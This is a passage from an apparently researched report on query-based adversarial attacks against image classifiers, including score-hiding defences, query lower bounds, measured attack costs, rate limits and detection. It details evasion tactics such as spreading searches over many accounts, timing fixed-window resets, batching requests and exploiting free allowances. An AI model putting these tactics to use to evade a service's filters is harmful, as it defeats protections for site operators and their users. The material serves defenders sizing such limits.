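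*Dashed Line Defense* also proves a limit on how often an attacker can beat a randomised version of the method if he has unlimited queries but keeps only the changes that appear to help. He succeeds with a probability of at most 1 in 2,048, assuming that the starting margin is at least one interval long, each trial changes the margin by at most a twelfth of an interval, and rising and falling strips are equally likely. In the experiments, the standard attack still fooled this version on 29.8 per cent of pictures, so the assumptions evidently fail for many of them.

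The defence leaves accuracy unchanged because it never alters the label, but it can badly damage calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. With two classes and the usual conversion of raw scores to probabilities, the margins of 5.85 and 5.9 would both give a confidence of about 99.7 per cent. After the distortion, the user would see 99.7 per cent for one and 51 per cent for the other.

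*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026, describes a different defense, which uses the true gradient of the margin, which the defender can calculate from the model's parameters. For each query, the system looks for probabilities that keep the same top class and stay fairly close to the true ones, but make the slopes the attacker measures point away from the true slopes. The method uses no randomness, so averaging repeated answers doesn't remove the distortion.

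The tests allowed 1,000 queries per picture and used untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the defence cut the success rate of Square Attack from 99.4 to 30.7 per cent under the ℓ∞ norm, and from 87.8 to 4.2 per cent under the ℓ2 norm. The remaining ℓ∞ successes took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence. This suggests the defence mainly stops long searches and does little for pictures that the model misclassifies after a few queries. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, the defence cut the ℓ∞ success rate from 97.9 to 33.8 per cent, but AAA cut it to 26.7 per cent.

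Accuracy did not fall, and computing time rose by about 15 per cent. But the scores changed a good deal. The absolute differences between the true and reported probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability between classes. The experiments did not measure calibration.

The tests included two attacks designed to overcome score defences, both on ViT-B/16. Against gradient confusion, averaging ten answers succeeded on 24.0 per cent of pictures, and reversing direction when progress stalled succeeded on 30.1 per cent. The second method did better against AAA, at 40.5 per cent. Ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8 per cent against gradient confusion on the same model. If the tests used the same norm, both specialised attacks were weaker than the ordinary one against gradient confusion, and we can learn little from them about an attacker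 who designs a method for that defence.

### The protection that remains

An attacker who suspects that the scores are false can ignore them and use a label-only attack. *Dashed Line Defense* acknowledges that its method neither helps nor hinders such attacks, and the same should be true of gradient confusion, which also preserves the label. At best, then, these defences force an attacker to make as many queries as removing the scores would, while letting users keep a rough indication of confidence.

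The value of either measure depends on how many more queries the best attacks need without scores than with them. *Gradient Confusion* still describes score-based attacks as typically needing fewer queries. The gap comes from how much information each answer carries as well as from the choice of algorithm. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so learning the signs of all 268,203 slopes for an Inception v3 picture would take at least 268,203 answers. But an attacker needs only a rough direction, so this limit protects the model much less than it might seem to.

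Hiding scores helps most when a service currently returns them but doesn't need to. An upload filter gains nothing from it, because users already see only the label, which the site can't hide.

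## How low can the number of queries go?

An attack that succeeds in 10,000 queries sets an upper bound on the number of queries needed, and that bound falls whenever somebody finds an attack that uses fewer. A lower bound is a number of queries below which no attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A defender who allows each user 1,000 queries because the best published attack takes 10,000 is relying on an upper bound. The limit stops that attack but may not stop a later one that needs 1,000 queries or fewer.

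Researchers find upper bounds by running or analysing attacks, while a lower bound needs a proof that covers every possible attack. The lower bounds described below are either very small or apply to simplified tasks.

### Finding a nearly cheapest input

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked when an attacker can evade a classifier at close to the lowest possible cost without making too many queries. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it allows, and may query any others. Every change to the blocked input has a cost, and the attacker has to find an allowed input whose cost is within a fixed factor of the minimum. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features, d, which means no faster than some fixed power of d, such as d². Exponential growth, by contrast, could double the number of queries with every extra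 feature.

Lowd and Meek gave efficient algorithms for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the toy filter does, and tested them on real spam data. Suppose the attacker wants to minimize the total size of the changes (the ℓ1 norm). The attacker then only needs to change the feature that moves the score most per unit of change. In the toy filter this is x₄. Lowering it by slightly more than 0.25 raises the score from 0.40 to just above 0.50, and no smaller total change gets the input accepted.

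Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to classifiers whose accepted or blocked region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. They found that the search is generally efficient for ℓ1 costs, whichever of the two regions is convex.

The toy filter, whose blocked region is convex, shows why convexity helps. To check whether any input with a total change of 0.2 or less gets through, the attacker submits eight inputs, each with one feature raised or lowered by 0.2. The highest score is 0.48, so the filter blocks all eight. Every other input within that total change is a weighted average of these eight, and a convex region contains every weighted average of its points, so the eight answers rule out all inputs within the limit. Lowering x₄ by 0.4 gives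 a score of 0.56, which the filter allows. The smallest total change that gets through is therefore between 0.2 and 0.4, and the attacker can keep halving this range until he is close to the true value, 0.25.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), an earlier paper on the same theory, points out that an attacker can achieve near-optimal evasion without reverse-engineering the filter's boundary, which is hard for convex regions in general. One of the paper's algorithms also handles linear classifiers with fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method.

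These results are upper bounds, and a polynomial number of queries can still be large. A round of the search above takes up to 2d queries, which is 536,406 for an Inception v3 photograph, as many as a full gradient estimate by finite differences. The number of queries also depends on how changes to the input are measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker would have to check every combination of raised and lowered features, or 16 inputs for the toy filter and 2 to the power of 268,203 for the photograph. The regions that a neural network accepts and blocks are generally not convex, so the theory doesn't cover the image classifiers in the earlier sections.

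### A lower bound by counting

The simplest lower bound comes from counting the possible answers. Suppose there are M equally likely possibilities, the attacker has to single out the right one, and each query returns one of K answers. After q queries, he has seen one of at most K^q sequences of answers. Each sequence leads him to one final choice, so to be sure of finding the right possibility he needs K^q to be at least M. This gives:

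q ≥ log M / log K

With M = 2²⁰, or about a million possibilities, and yes-or-no answers, the bound is 20 queries. If each answer is instead one of 1,000 labels, as on ImageNet, the bound is three. A limit of 20 queries would be hard on ordinary users of many services, so this bound alone guarantees very little.

The bound is low because it assumes every query can split the remaining possibilities evenly. If each query can test only one possibility, the attacker needs about half a million queries on average to find the right one among a million. A defender can't tell from counting answers which case applies.

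More possibilities raise the bound only if the attacker has to pick out one of them. If one in a thousand patterns of raised and lowered colour values misleads the model, the relevant number of possibilities is a thousand, and the bound for yes-or-no answers is ten queries.

### A bound from the entropy of the boundary

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2021) used this kind of counting to prove a theorem about trained classifiers. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but doesn't know which examples the defender trained on or any random choices the algorithm made. Training could have produced many different classifiers, so the attacker has to use queries to learn about the one he faces.

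He first makes all his queries, then has to commit to a rule that assigns every possible input an altered version within ε. The rule succeeds if it misleads the classifier on at least half of the inputs that a white-box attacker could have used. Let s be the largest share of the possible classifiers that any single rule defeats, and κ the probability of failure that the attacker accepts. The theorem of Głuch and Urbanke then says:

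q ≥ log₂ [(1 − κ) / s]

The proof follows the counting argument, since q yes-or-no answers can lead the attacker to at most 2^q different rules. Each rule defeats at most a share s of the classifiers, so together they defeat at most 2^q × s. The attacker needs this total share to be at least 1 − κ. If the best rule works on one classifier in a million and κ is 0.01, he needs at least 20 queries. To guarantee 1,000 queries, the defender would need a training process so unpredictable that no rule defeats more than about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the classifiers it might produce. Głuch and Urbanke describe this unpredictability as the entropy of the decision boundary.

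The analysis measures changes by the ℓ2 norm. The theorem assumes two classes that don't overlap and an attacker who doesn't know the training data. An attacker who has the training set and knows that the algorithm makes no random choices can train an identical classifier and needs no queries.

The definition of success limits what a defender can conclude from a bound on queries. The user of the upload filter wants to get one particular picture through and doesn't need a rule that works on half of all attackable pictures. He can also keep querying while he works on that picture. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that how many queries a single given input takes is a separate question. Even if their bound is 1,000 queries, an attacker might evade the filter on one picture after ten.

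Głuch and Urbanke applied the theorem to two synthetic tasks. In the first, the data lie on two parallel line segments in a plane, each of length m and a distance z apart, with one class on each. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier with 2m training examples gives each input the label of the closest example. The attacker may move an input by z/10. They prove that he needs at least a number of queries proportional to m to come within a certain fraction of the white-box result. The boundary at each point depends only on the few examples nearby, so what he learns at one end of the segments doesn't help him at the other.

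A linear classifier on the same data would be much easier to attack. Its boundary is a straight line, so an attacker can determine all of it by using two binary searches to find two points on it. The number of queries doesn't depend on m.

The second task has points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier is a small neural network that squares its hidden values, which makes its boundary an ellipsoid. Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to d. They prove this for a simplified classifier whose errors all lie in one randomly placed cap of a sphere, but extending the proof to the real network depends on a conjecture that the network's errors are no easier to exploit. They expect that an attack with a number of queries proportional to d² exists, because it takes about d² numbers to describe an ellipsoid.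 The two bounds differ by a factor of d, even for an artificial task and a very simple network.

Another of their theorems connects the bound to accuracy. Suppose a classifier has error rate δ, a white-box attacker can mislead it on a share η of inputs, and each input's probability of being misclassified, taken over the possible training sets, is at most Cδ. An attacker who relies on queries then needs at least log₂(η / 3Cδ) of them. In experiments by Gilmer and colleagues on the spheres with d = 500, the network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet about half of its inputs were open to attack. With C = 1, the bound for that network is 64 queries, but it is only six for a classifier that errs on 1 per cent of inputs and is open to attack on all of them.

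Głuch and Urbanke suggest that defenders could add randomness to a classifier to increase its entropy, and describe a construction that at most doubles the error rate. They also suspect that neural networks and linear classifiers are much less secure than nearest-neighbour methods because their boundaries are simpler. None of these theorems gives a usable minimum number of queries for a network that classifies photographs, so anyone setting a query limit for one has to look at how many queries attacks have used in experiments.

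### Measured counts from 2017 to 2026

Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017) noted in *Query-limited black-box attacks to classifiers* that earlier papers on black-box attacks reported their query numbers but hadn't made reducing them a main goal. When the attacker could see the classifier's scores, their method used about 30 per cent as many queries as random changes did, and less than 10 per cent when the attacker could make only small changes. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers took millions of queries at the time.

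The table shows later results on ImageNet, all with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. The medians cover only successful attacks. The four ResNet-50 results come from a single comparison by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, which used 200 images and allowed 5,000 queries per image. DPAttack is their own method.

| Attack | Feedback | Goal | Classifier | Success rate | Median queries |
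|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (2018) | All scores | Random target | Inception v3 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| NES with substitute scores (2018) | Label only | Random target | Inception v3 | 90% | 2.7 million |
| Square Attack (2019) | All scores | Any wrong answer | Inception v3 | 99.7% | 24 |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | Label only | Any wrong answer | ResNet-50 | 21% | 149 |
| RayS (2020) | Label only | Any wrong answer | ResNet-50 | 100% | 263 |
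| ADBA (before 2026) | Label only | Any wrong answer | ResNet-50 | 100% | 102 |
| DPAttack (2026) | Label only | Any wrong answer | ResNet-50 | 100% | 39 |

The median number of queries for label-only attacks that succeeded on every picture fell from 263 to 39. At Clarifai's minimum rate, 39 queries would cost about nine cents. Targeted attacks also need fewer queries than before. Square Attack's median on Inception v3, with scores and a random target, was about a quarter of the NES figure. Liu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so the table has no recent figure for a label-only attack with a random target.

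HopSkipJump's success rate stayed between 16.5 and 23 per cent at every limit from 200 to 5,000 queries, so allowing more queries barely helped in this test. Its median of 149 queries covers only the few pictures on which it succeeded quickly, so it isn't comparable with the medians of attacks that succeeded on every picture.

Success rates at a fixed limit avoid this problem. Suppose a service had used the results for RayS to set a limit of 100 queries per picture. Against the same classifier, RayS succeeds on 25 per cent of the pictures within that limit, ADBA on 49.5 per cent and DPAttack on 66 per cent. The limit would therefore protect three quarters of the pictures from RayS but only about one third from DPAttack.

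DPAttack needs fewer queries largely because it starts closer to the boundary. It builds its first alteration from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the original picture, which takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary is 0.069 along this starting direction, compared with 0.339 along ADBA's, and the attacker only has to bring the distance down to 0.05. DPAttack then searches over groups of colour values that it raises or lowers together, so it works with about 6,000 to 20,000 groups instead of about 150,000 separate values.

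General knowledge about pictures and networks can therefore replace queries to the target. One version of DPAttack, with a fixed block-size setting, succeeded on 37 per cent of pictures within ten queries. Liu and colleagues chose this setting because it gave the highest average success rate in their tests, and the ten queries don't include those used to find it. The version in the table chooses the setting separately for each picture, which takes about 15 queries on an ordinary model.

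An attack can need far fewer queries in practice than its proved guarantee allows for. Liu and colleagues also analysed an attacker who tries random patterns of raised and lowered values on a small CIFAR-10 picture. With an unknown constant set to 1, their formula gives about 15 trillion patterns for an even chance of finding one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 to the gradient. They note that attackers don't need to follow the gradient so strictly.

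Some commercial services can also be fooled with few queries. On Google Cloud Vision, with ε at 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on all the test pictures with an average of 19 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53 per cent. But for some models, a minority of pictures take many more queries. Against a large CLIP model, which matches pictures with text descriptions, DPAttack succeeded on half of the test pictures within 100 queries and on 78.5 per cent within 1,000. With a limit of 40,000, it succeeded on all of them, taking a median of 103 queries and a mean of 1,555. A query limit based on the median would therefore be a poor guide to how well the hardest pictures are protected.

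The gap in queries between attacks that see scores and attacks that see only labels has narrowed too. Square Attack averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50 with scores, while DPAttack averaged 180 with labels only. These figures come from separate tests, so the ratio of about 2.5 is rough, but it is far below the factor of more than 200 from 2018.

### Adversarially trained models

A defender can also try to increase the number of queries an attacker needs by changing the model. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on misleading inputs with their correct labels. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested untargeted attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. With at most 1,000 queries per picture, Square Attack succeeded on 79 per cent of pictures against an ordinary ResNet-50 and on 16 per cent against an adversarially trained one.

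The next table gives success rates against four adversarially trained models. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong white-box attacks for testing models. SignFlip is a label-only attack that also had 1,000 queries. Swin-L is a much larger network trained with extensive data augmentation, meaning many altered versions of the training pictures.

| Model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
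| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

Adversarial training seems to protect these models in two ways. First, some pictures may have no misleading version within ε, so no number of queries would find one. Even with full access to the model, AutoAttack fails on more than half of the pictures for ResNet-50. Second, Square Attack misses many of the misleading inputs that do exist. Within 1,000 queries, it succeeds on only 33 to 41 per cent as many pictures as AutoAttack.

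Allowing more queries doesn't necessarily close this gap. Djilani and colleagues tested TREMBA, an attack that prepares on other models before it queries the target. It succeeded on 89.6 per cent of pictures against the ordinary ResNet-50 with about 4,000 queries, but on only 3.6 per cent against the adversarially trained one. Four times as many queries raised this to 5.2 per cent. The result is specific to TREMBA, which prepared on ordinary models that may be a poor guide to a robust target.

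The protection looks weaker against newer attacks. Liu and colleagues ran the fixed version of DPAttack with a limit of 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained WideResNet on ImageNet. It succeeded on 50.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 95.5 per cent on the ordinary ResNet-50, and successful attacks took a median of 73 queries, compared with 44. The two networks differ in more than their training. The medians also understate the increase in queries needed, because they leave out every picture on which the attack ran out of queries.

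In that test, adversarial training reduced the number of pictures the attacker could use much more than it lengthened the successful searches. The training helps most when the attacker needs one particular picture to get through. A spammer with hundreds of interchangeable pictures could try up to 100 queries on each, give up on the difficult ones and post the rest.

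## What does a cap on queries do to the attacker?

A cap on queries delays the attacker in proportion to the number of queries the search needs. At one query a minute, a search of 39 queries takes 39 minutes and a search of 2.7 million takes about five years. How much this protects the model depends on how many accounts the attacker can get, what the queries cost and how the defender uses the time.

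### Who may query, how often and how much in total

A service can limit who may query the model, cap the queries from each account, or cap the queries from all accounts combined. OWASP calls the first measure "model access control". The service checks each user's identity and permissions, and gives them access only to the models and functions their role requires. MITRE also recommends requiring users to verify their identities before querying a production model.

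Access control reduces the number of people who can start a search and ties each query to an identity, which a per-account cap requires. It doesn't stop an attacker who is already an authorised user, has taken over such a user's account, or finds a way around the login. Some services also have to stay open to the public.

Other systems don't have to give outsiders any answers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, gives the example of a model that looks for malware on a company's network. The company has no reason to let outsiders query it. An attacker may have to rely on indirect signs, such as his malware going silent, which suggests that the model has caught it. Each trial then takes much longer than a call to a public interface.

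For services that answer outsiders, OWASP recommends a rate limit for each user, API key (the code that identifies a customer's program) or session. If users don't log in, the service can count queries by internet address or device. OWASP also recommends a cap on total use, to defend against attackers who spread their queries over many accounts. The purpose of these limits is to slow down experiments on the model, whereas services have long used rate limits to protect their performance.

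### From queries to days

If a search takes Q queries, each account may send r queries per unit of time, and the attacker has k accounts, the search takes:

T = Q / (r × k)

OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries under a limit of one query a minute. With a single account, the attack takes about seven days. The table applies the same limit to median query counts from the earlier sections, all for an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 on ImageNet classifiers. It excludes the service's response time.

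| Search | Median queries | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, scores, any wrong answer | 24 | 24 minutes | No wait |
| DPAttack, labels only, any wrong answer | 39 | 39 minutes | No wait |
| Square Attack, scores, random target | 2,859 | 2 days | 29 minutes |
| NES, scores, random target | 11,550 | 8 days | 1.9 hours |
| NES, labels only, random target | 2.7 million | 5.1 years | 19 days |

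An attacker with 100 accounts doesn't wait at all for the two shortest searches, because no account has to send more than one query.

OWASP advises defenders to estimate how many queries an attack needs and calculate the resulting delay. It lists typical volumes of thousands of queries for an evasion attack by someone who doesn't know the model, and about a tenth as many for someone who knows it fully. Adversarial patches, which are small, conspicuous changes such as a sticker, take tens of queries, and transfer attacks take none on the target. At one query a minute, thousands of queries take roughly a day to a week, but DPAttack's median is 39 minutes. A defender who relies on the general figure could therefore overestimate the delay more than a hundredfold. OWASP also suggests using attack test results, which is safer if the tests include recent attacks.

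The delay also depends on how the service counts queries. A limit of 60 queries an hour allows the same average rate as one a minute, but an attacker can use all 60 at once and finish a 39-query search in seconds. If the count resets on the hour, he can send 60 queries just before the reset and another 60 just after it. A sliding window, which always counts queries from the last 60 minutes, prevents this. MITRE recommends limits on short bursts and simultaneous requests, and quotas over longer periods.

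A service that limits requests instead of pictures may allow much faster searches. The NES attack uses 50 pictures for each estimate of the gradient and can send them all before receiving any answers. If the service accepts 50 pictures in one request, the median search takes 231 requests. At one request a minute, that is just under four hours instead of eight days. In a separate entry on the resources a single request may use, MITRE recommends limiting the size of such batches.

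A long-term quota limits how far a search can get. Ilyas and colleagues note that an attacker who is limited to L queries and uses N for each estimate can take L/N steps. With a quota of 1,000 queries a month and 50 queries per estimate, the attacker can take 20 steps a month. The median NES search took about 231 steps, so one account would need nearly a year. DPAttack averages 180 queries per search, so the same quota would allow about five searches a month.

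### Spreading the search over many accounts

In the formula, 100 accounts have the same effect as raising the limit a hundredfold. The attacker can switch accounts between queries and still use each answer to choose the next input, so the search doesn't need to be divided among the accounts.

An attacker can get around a per-account cap by using more accounts, but only until the service's response time becomes the limit. Each query in Square Attack depends on the result of the one before, so if the service takes one second to answer, a search of 2,859 queries takes at least 48 minutes. If each account is limited to one query a minute, 60 accounts are enough to reach that speed, and adding more doesn't help. NES can make use of more accounts because the 50 queries in each step are independent and can be sent at the same time.

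An attacker may not need extra accounts to exceed the cap. OWASP warns that the real limit can be higher than the configured one if a service runs several copies of a model. If each copy keeps its own count, an attacker who can reach ten copies gets ten times the allowance.

A service can keep k small by making accounts harder to get. OWASP suggests multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs) and identity checks. MITRE advises services to watch for requests spread over many sources, attackers who rotate between accounts, and stolen credentials. Stolen accounts are a particular problem because the attacker skips the checks at registration.

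A cap on total use works differently. If the service answers at most R queries per unit of time from all users together, the search takes at least:

T = Q / R

The number of accounts no longer appears in the formula. With both kinds of cap in place, the attacker's maximum rate is the smaller of r × k and R.

A cap on a service's total queries has to leave room for its ordinary users. Suppose a service allows 1,000 queries a minute and its ordinary users send 900. If it always serves them first, an attacker gets at most 100 a minute, and a search of 2.7 million queries takes about 19 days. In practice, the service may not be able to tell which users are ordinary. If it picks requests at random when overloaded, an attacker who sends 9,000 requests a minute gets about 91 per cent of the capacity and finishes in about two days. The service would also refuse about nine in ten requests from ordinary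 users, so an attacker could use the cap to block most ordinary use, though the defender would notice.

A total cap does almost nothing against a short search, because a search of 39 queries fits easily into the spare capacity of a service that handles 1,000 a minute. The defender would need another way to notice the search or a much lower cap on each account.

### The price of a search

An attacker in a hurry may have to pay for extra accounts as well as for queries. If p is the price of a query and a the cost of getting an account, a search with k accounts costs:

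C = pQ + ak

Suppose the attacker wants to finish the search of 2.7 million queries within 30 days. Under a cap of one query a minute, an account can send 43,200 queries in that time, so he needs 63 accounts. The queries cost $6,480 at Clarifai's 2018 price. At one dollar each, the accounts add only $63, but if identity checks raise the cost of an account to $100, the accounts add $6,300 and almost double the total. The median NES search with scores needs only one account to finish in 30 days, so the same checks would add at most $100.

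Free allowances can undo part of this. If every new account received Clarifai's allowance of 2,500 free predictions, an attacker could have run the median NES search for free with five accounts, and the search of 2.7 million queries with 1,080. A service that gives new users free queries therefore has a second reason to make accounts harder to get.

Charging for queries also affects honest customers, because a company that screens a million pictures pays as much as an attacker who sends a million trial inputs. A price high enough to deter a short search would drive away most customers, since even at a hundred times Clarifai's price, 39 queries would cost only about nine dollars.

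Reusing an input lowers the cost per use further. An attacker who spends $6,480 on an input and uses it 10,000 times pays about 65 cents per use. The attack on Cylance's malware detector, which is in MITRE's catalogue, was reusable. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber created a single string that hid malicious files from the detector when appended to them.

An attacker can't spread the delay in the same way, because he has to wait for the whole search to finish before he can use the result. After that, he can use it without waiting again. A rate limit therefore protects a service best before the attacker has found an input that works. If each new picture needs a new search, the limit also restricts how many misleading pictures he can produce. At one query a minute and an average of 180 queries per picture, one account could produce about eight a day with DPAttack,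 and 100 accounts about 800.

### What the defender can do with the delay

OWASP describes rate limits as a way to slow attacks rather than prevent them. The delay makes an attack less practical and gives the defender a chance to detect it and respond. In OWASP's example, a delay of seven days may reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, "especially if the detection is active". If the defender never looks at the queries, the limit only delays the attack, although some attackers may give up.

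Suppose, for illustration, that the defender has a 10 per cent chance each day of noticing and stopping a search. The defender would then have a 57 per cent chance of stopping an eight-day search, an 86 per cent chance of stopping a 19-day search, and only about a 0.3 per cent chance of stopping a 39-minute search. The same monitoring can therefore be much more effective against a long search than a short one.

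Spreading the search over several accounts shortens the delay but does not necessarily reduce the chance of being caught. At one query a minute, a search of 2.7 million queries takes one account 1,875 days, or 100 accounts 18.75 days each, so the total days of account activity are the same. If the 10 per cent chance applies separately to each account on each day, and catching one account leads the defender to the rest, splitting the search does not make the attacker less likely to be caught. Splitting does help if the defender closes only the account that was caught, because the other 99 can continue.

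OWASP recommends that a service record every breach of a limit and treat it as a possible incident. The defender may then slow the account further, suspend it or investigate where the queries came from. An attacker who knows the limit can avoid this response by staying just below it, but must then accept the full delay that the limit imposes.

A cap also gives the defender time to replace the model. If a site installs a new filter every 30 days and the attacker needs eight days to find a misleading input, that input works for at most 22 days. If he needs more than 30 days, the site replaces the filter before he finishes. This assumes that the new filter doesn't make the same mistakes as the old one. Inputs that mislead one model often mislead similar ones, so the old input may still work, or the attacker may need only a little more searching to find a new one.

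### The cost to ordinary users

Lower caps give more protection but inconvenience more people. OWASP recommends basing them on records of how people use the service or on the expected workload. If a service with a million users sets its cap so that 99 per cent of them never reach it, 10,000 users still will, some of whom may be its best customers.

The same formula gives the cap needed to produce a given delay. To make a search of Q queries last 30 days with one account, the service can allow Q/30 queries a day. For 10,000 queries, that is 333 a day, which would satisfy most people who upload their own pictures. For 180 queries, DPAttack's average, the cap is six a day, and for the median of 39 it is about one. A limit of one upload a day would be impractical for a photo-sharing site, and even more so for a company that sells image classification.

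A service can give different caps to different users. New accounts could start with a few queries a day and get more after an identity check, while business customers could have a cap that suits their contract. This reduces the burden on established users, but it also makes a stolen business account much more useful to an attacker than a new one.

Counting queries by internet address is less fair than counting them by account. Everyone in an office or university may share an address, so one heavy user could use up the allowance for all of them. An attacker who can switch addresses also gets a new allowance each time.

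Some systems can't limit queries without failing at their job. OWASP lists emergency dispatch, medical triage, and identity or fraud checks that have to work in real time. If an emergency service receives an unusual number of calls after an accident, its model still has to process them all.

OWASP also lists security monitoring that has to examine all traffic. Here a careless limit could directly help the attacker. If a malware detector stops examining files after the first 1,000, an attacker can send 1,000 harmless files and then the malicious one. To prevent this, the detector would have to block every file it doesn't examine, including legitimate ones. An upload filter would also have to either let through or block the pictures it doesn't examine, but it can hold them for a few hours without much harm.

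In other systems, the way the system is used already limits the number of queries. OWASP gives medical imaging and human-supervised processes as examples. An attacker who has to place an object in a scanner for every trial can't run thousands of trials unnoticed. If a model's supplier can't sensibly limit its use but the organisation running it can, OWASP recommends that the two agree in writing on who is responsible.

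### Do limits make a model more robust?

Researchers usually call a model robust if it keeps giving the right answer when an attacker changes the input by up to ε. A cap on queries doesn't make a model more robust in this sense, because it doesn't change any of the model's answers. The toy filter accepts (0.65, 0.35, 0.65, 0.35) however long the attacker takes to find it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) make a general form of this objection in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They argue that artificially limiting an attacker's computing power, for example to fewer than several thousand steps of an attack, is not meaningful. If two defences are equally robust but an attack takes ten seconds on the first and one second on the second, the extra time doesn't make the first more robust.

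Athalye and colleagues had good reason to distrust defences that relied on an attack being difficult. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the seven randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its developers had tested it against attacks on small sets of these random changes, and the strongest attack had left Inception v3 with an accuracy of 32.8 per cent. The developers dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of the changes and reduced the accuracy to zero.

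Their objection, however, is about computing power, and all nine defences were meant to withstand an attacker with white-box access. A limit on computing power is only an assumption about the attacker, who may buy a faster machine or find a better method. The service enforces a rate limit, which a faster machine doesn't get round. An attacker can get round it by opening more accounts, so the two kinds of limit differ little when accounts are free and nobody checks them.

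The objection applies more directly to research that tests a defence with a fixed query budget. Square Attack's low success rates against the adversarially trained models, for example, are for one attack with a budget of 1,000 queries. AutoAttack succeeded on many more pictures, so Square Attack's failure on a picture doesn't mean that the model is safe on it.

Eykholt and colleagues reply that security depends on the whole system, of which the model is only a small part. They argue that researchers have made the worst case, an attacker with unlimited access to an isolated model, the standard test for every defence. This encourages work on the model alone. All 31 evasion defences in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source collection from IBM, change the model or filter its inputs, and none limits what a user can do.

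They compare a model with a login page. After a few failed password guesses, a website locks the account for a while and raises an alert. People consider this useful even though an attacker with unlimited guesses would get in. They think a service can treat a stream of trial inputs the same way.

The comparison with password guessing is imperfect because a wrong guess rules out only one password, while a model's answer can show the attacker how to change the next input. Ten guesses at a random four-digit code have a one in a thousand chance of success. In one test of DPAttack, ten queries were enough to mislead the model on 37 per cent of the pictures. A limit that honest users rarely notice can therefore stop nearly all guessing on a login page, but it often can't protect a classifier as well.

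Eykholt and colleagues are more convincing about the access that attacks assume. They examine a 2023 attack on a model that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse with white-box access to the model, although a hospital would normally leave such a system to its IT staff. In one version, the attacker knows only about 30 per cent of the access log, but the log averages some 82,500 entries a week, so that is nearly 25,000 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140 entries from his own work. An attacker with this much access has probably already defeated other parts of the hospital's security.

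They also found that the attacker in each of four cases from MITRE's catalogue had, or could have had, a way to make unlimited queries. In one, two people in China used manipulated photographs and a modified phone to deceive a face-recognition system that protected a tax service. According to MITRE, the two fraudulently collected $77 million. The app apparently let them try as often as they liked. A cap might have made their work harder, but it wouldn't have stopped them if they needed only a few attempts, and the case doesn't show how many they needed.

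Eykholt and colleagues' experiments give less support to a rate limit used alone. They ran Square Attack 100 times on each of two small networks trained on CIFAR-10. It needed an average of 63 queries against the ordinary network and 72 against the one with adversarial training. At one query a minute, the average search would take little more than an hour. These figures are rough, partly because the attack succeeded in all 100 trials against the adversarially trained network but lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point in another test. Still, a defender would have to react within about an hour, which is why they combine delay with automatic detection.

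Eykholt and colleagues accept that delay has no effect on an attacker who already has a misleading input, and that only a robust model can stop such an attacker. They and Athalye and colleagues therefore disagree less than the tone of the dispute suggests. Athalye and colleagues show that a defence isn't robust just because today's attacks on it are slow. Eykholt and colleagues make a good case that a measure can be worth having even if it adds no robustness, but they didn't test a rate limit on a working service.

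Athalye and colleagues ask for testable claims, such as a specific accuracy at a given ε and level of access. A service could describe a rate limit in the same way. For example, it could state how many days the best known attack takes with ten accounts and 100 queries a day for each, and what share of pictures it succeeds on. Such a claim would need regular checking, because new attacks keep reducing the number of queries needed.

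## Can the defender notice the search while it is under way?

A defender's chance of noticing a search, which the earlier example put at 10 per cent a day, depends on what he looks for. A search on an upload filter usually produces two kinds of evidence: the filter rejects many of the trial pictures, and they are nearly identical.

### Rejected queries

Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the target model puts it in a bad class. An accepted picture costs the attacker almost nothing, because the site simply posts it. After a flagged one, the site may slow down, suspend or close his account. They therefore measure an attack by its cost instead of its number of queries:

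cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

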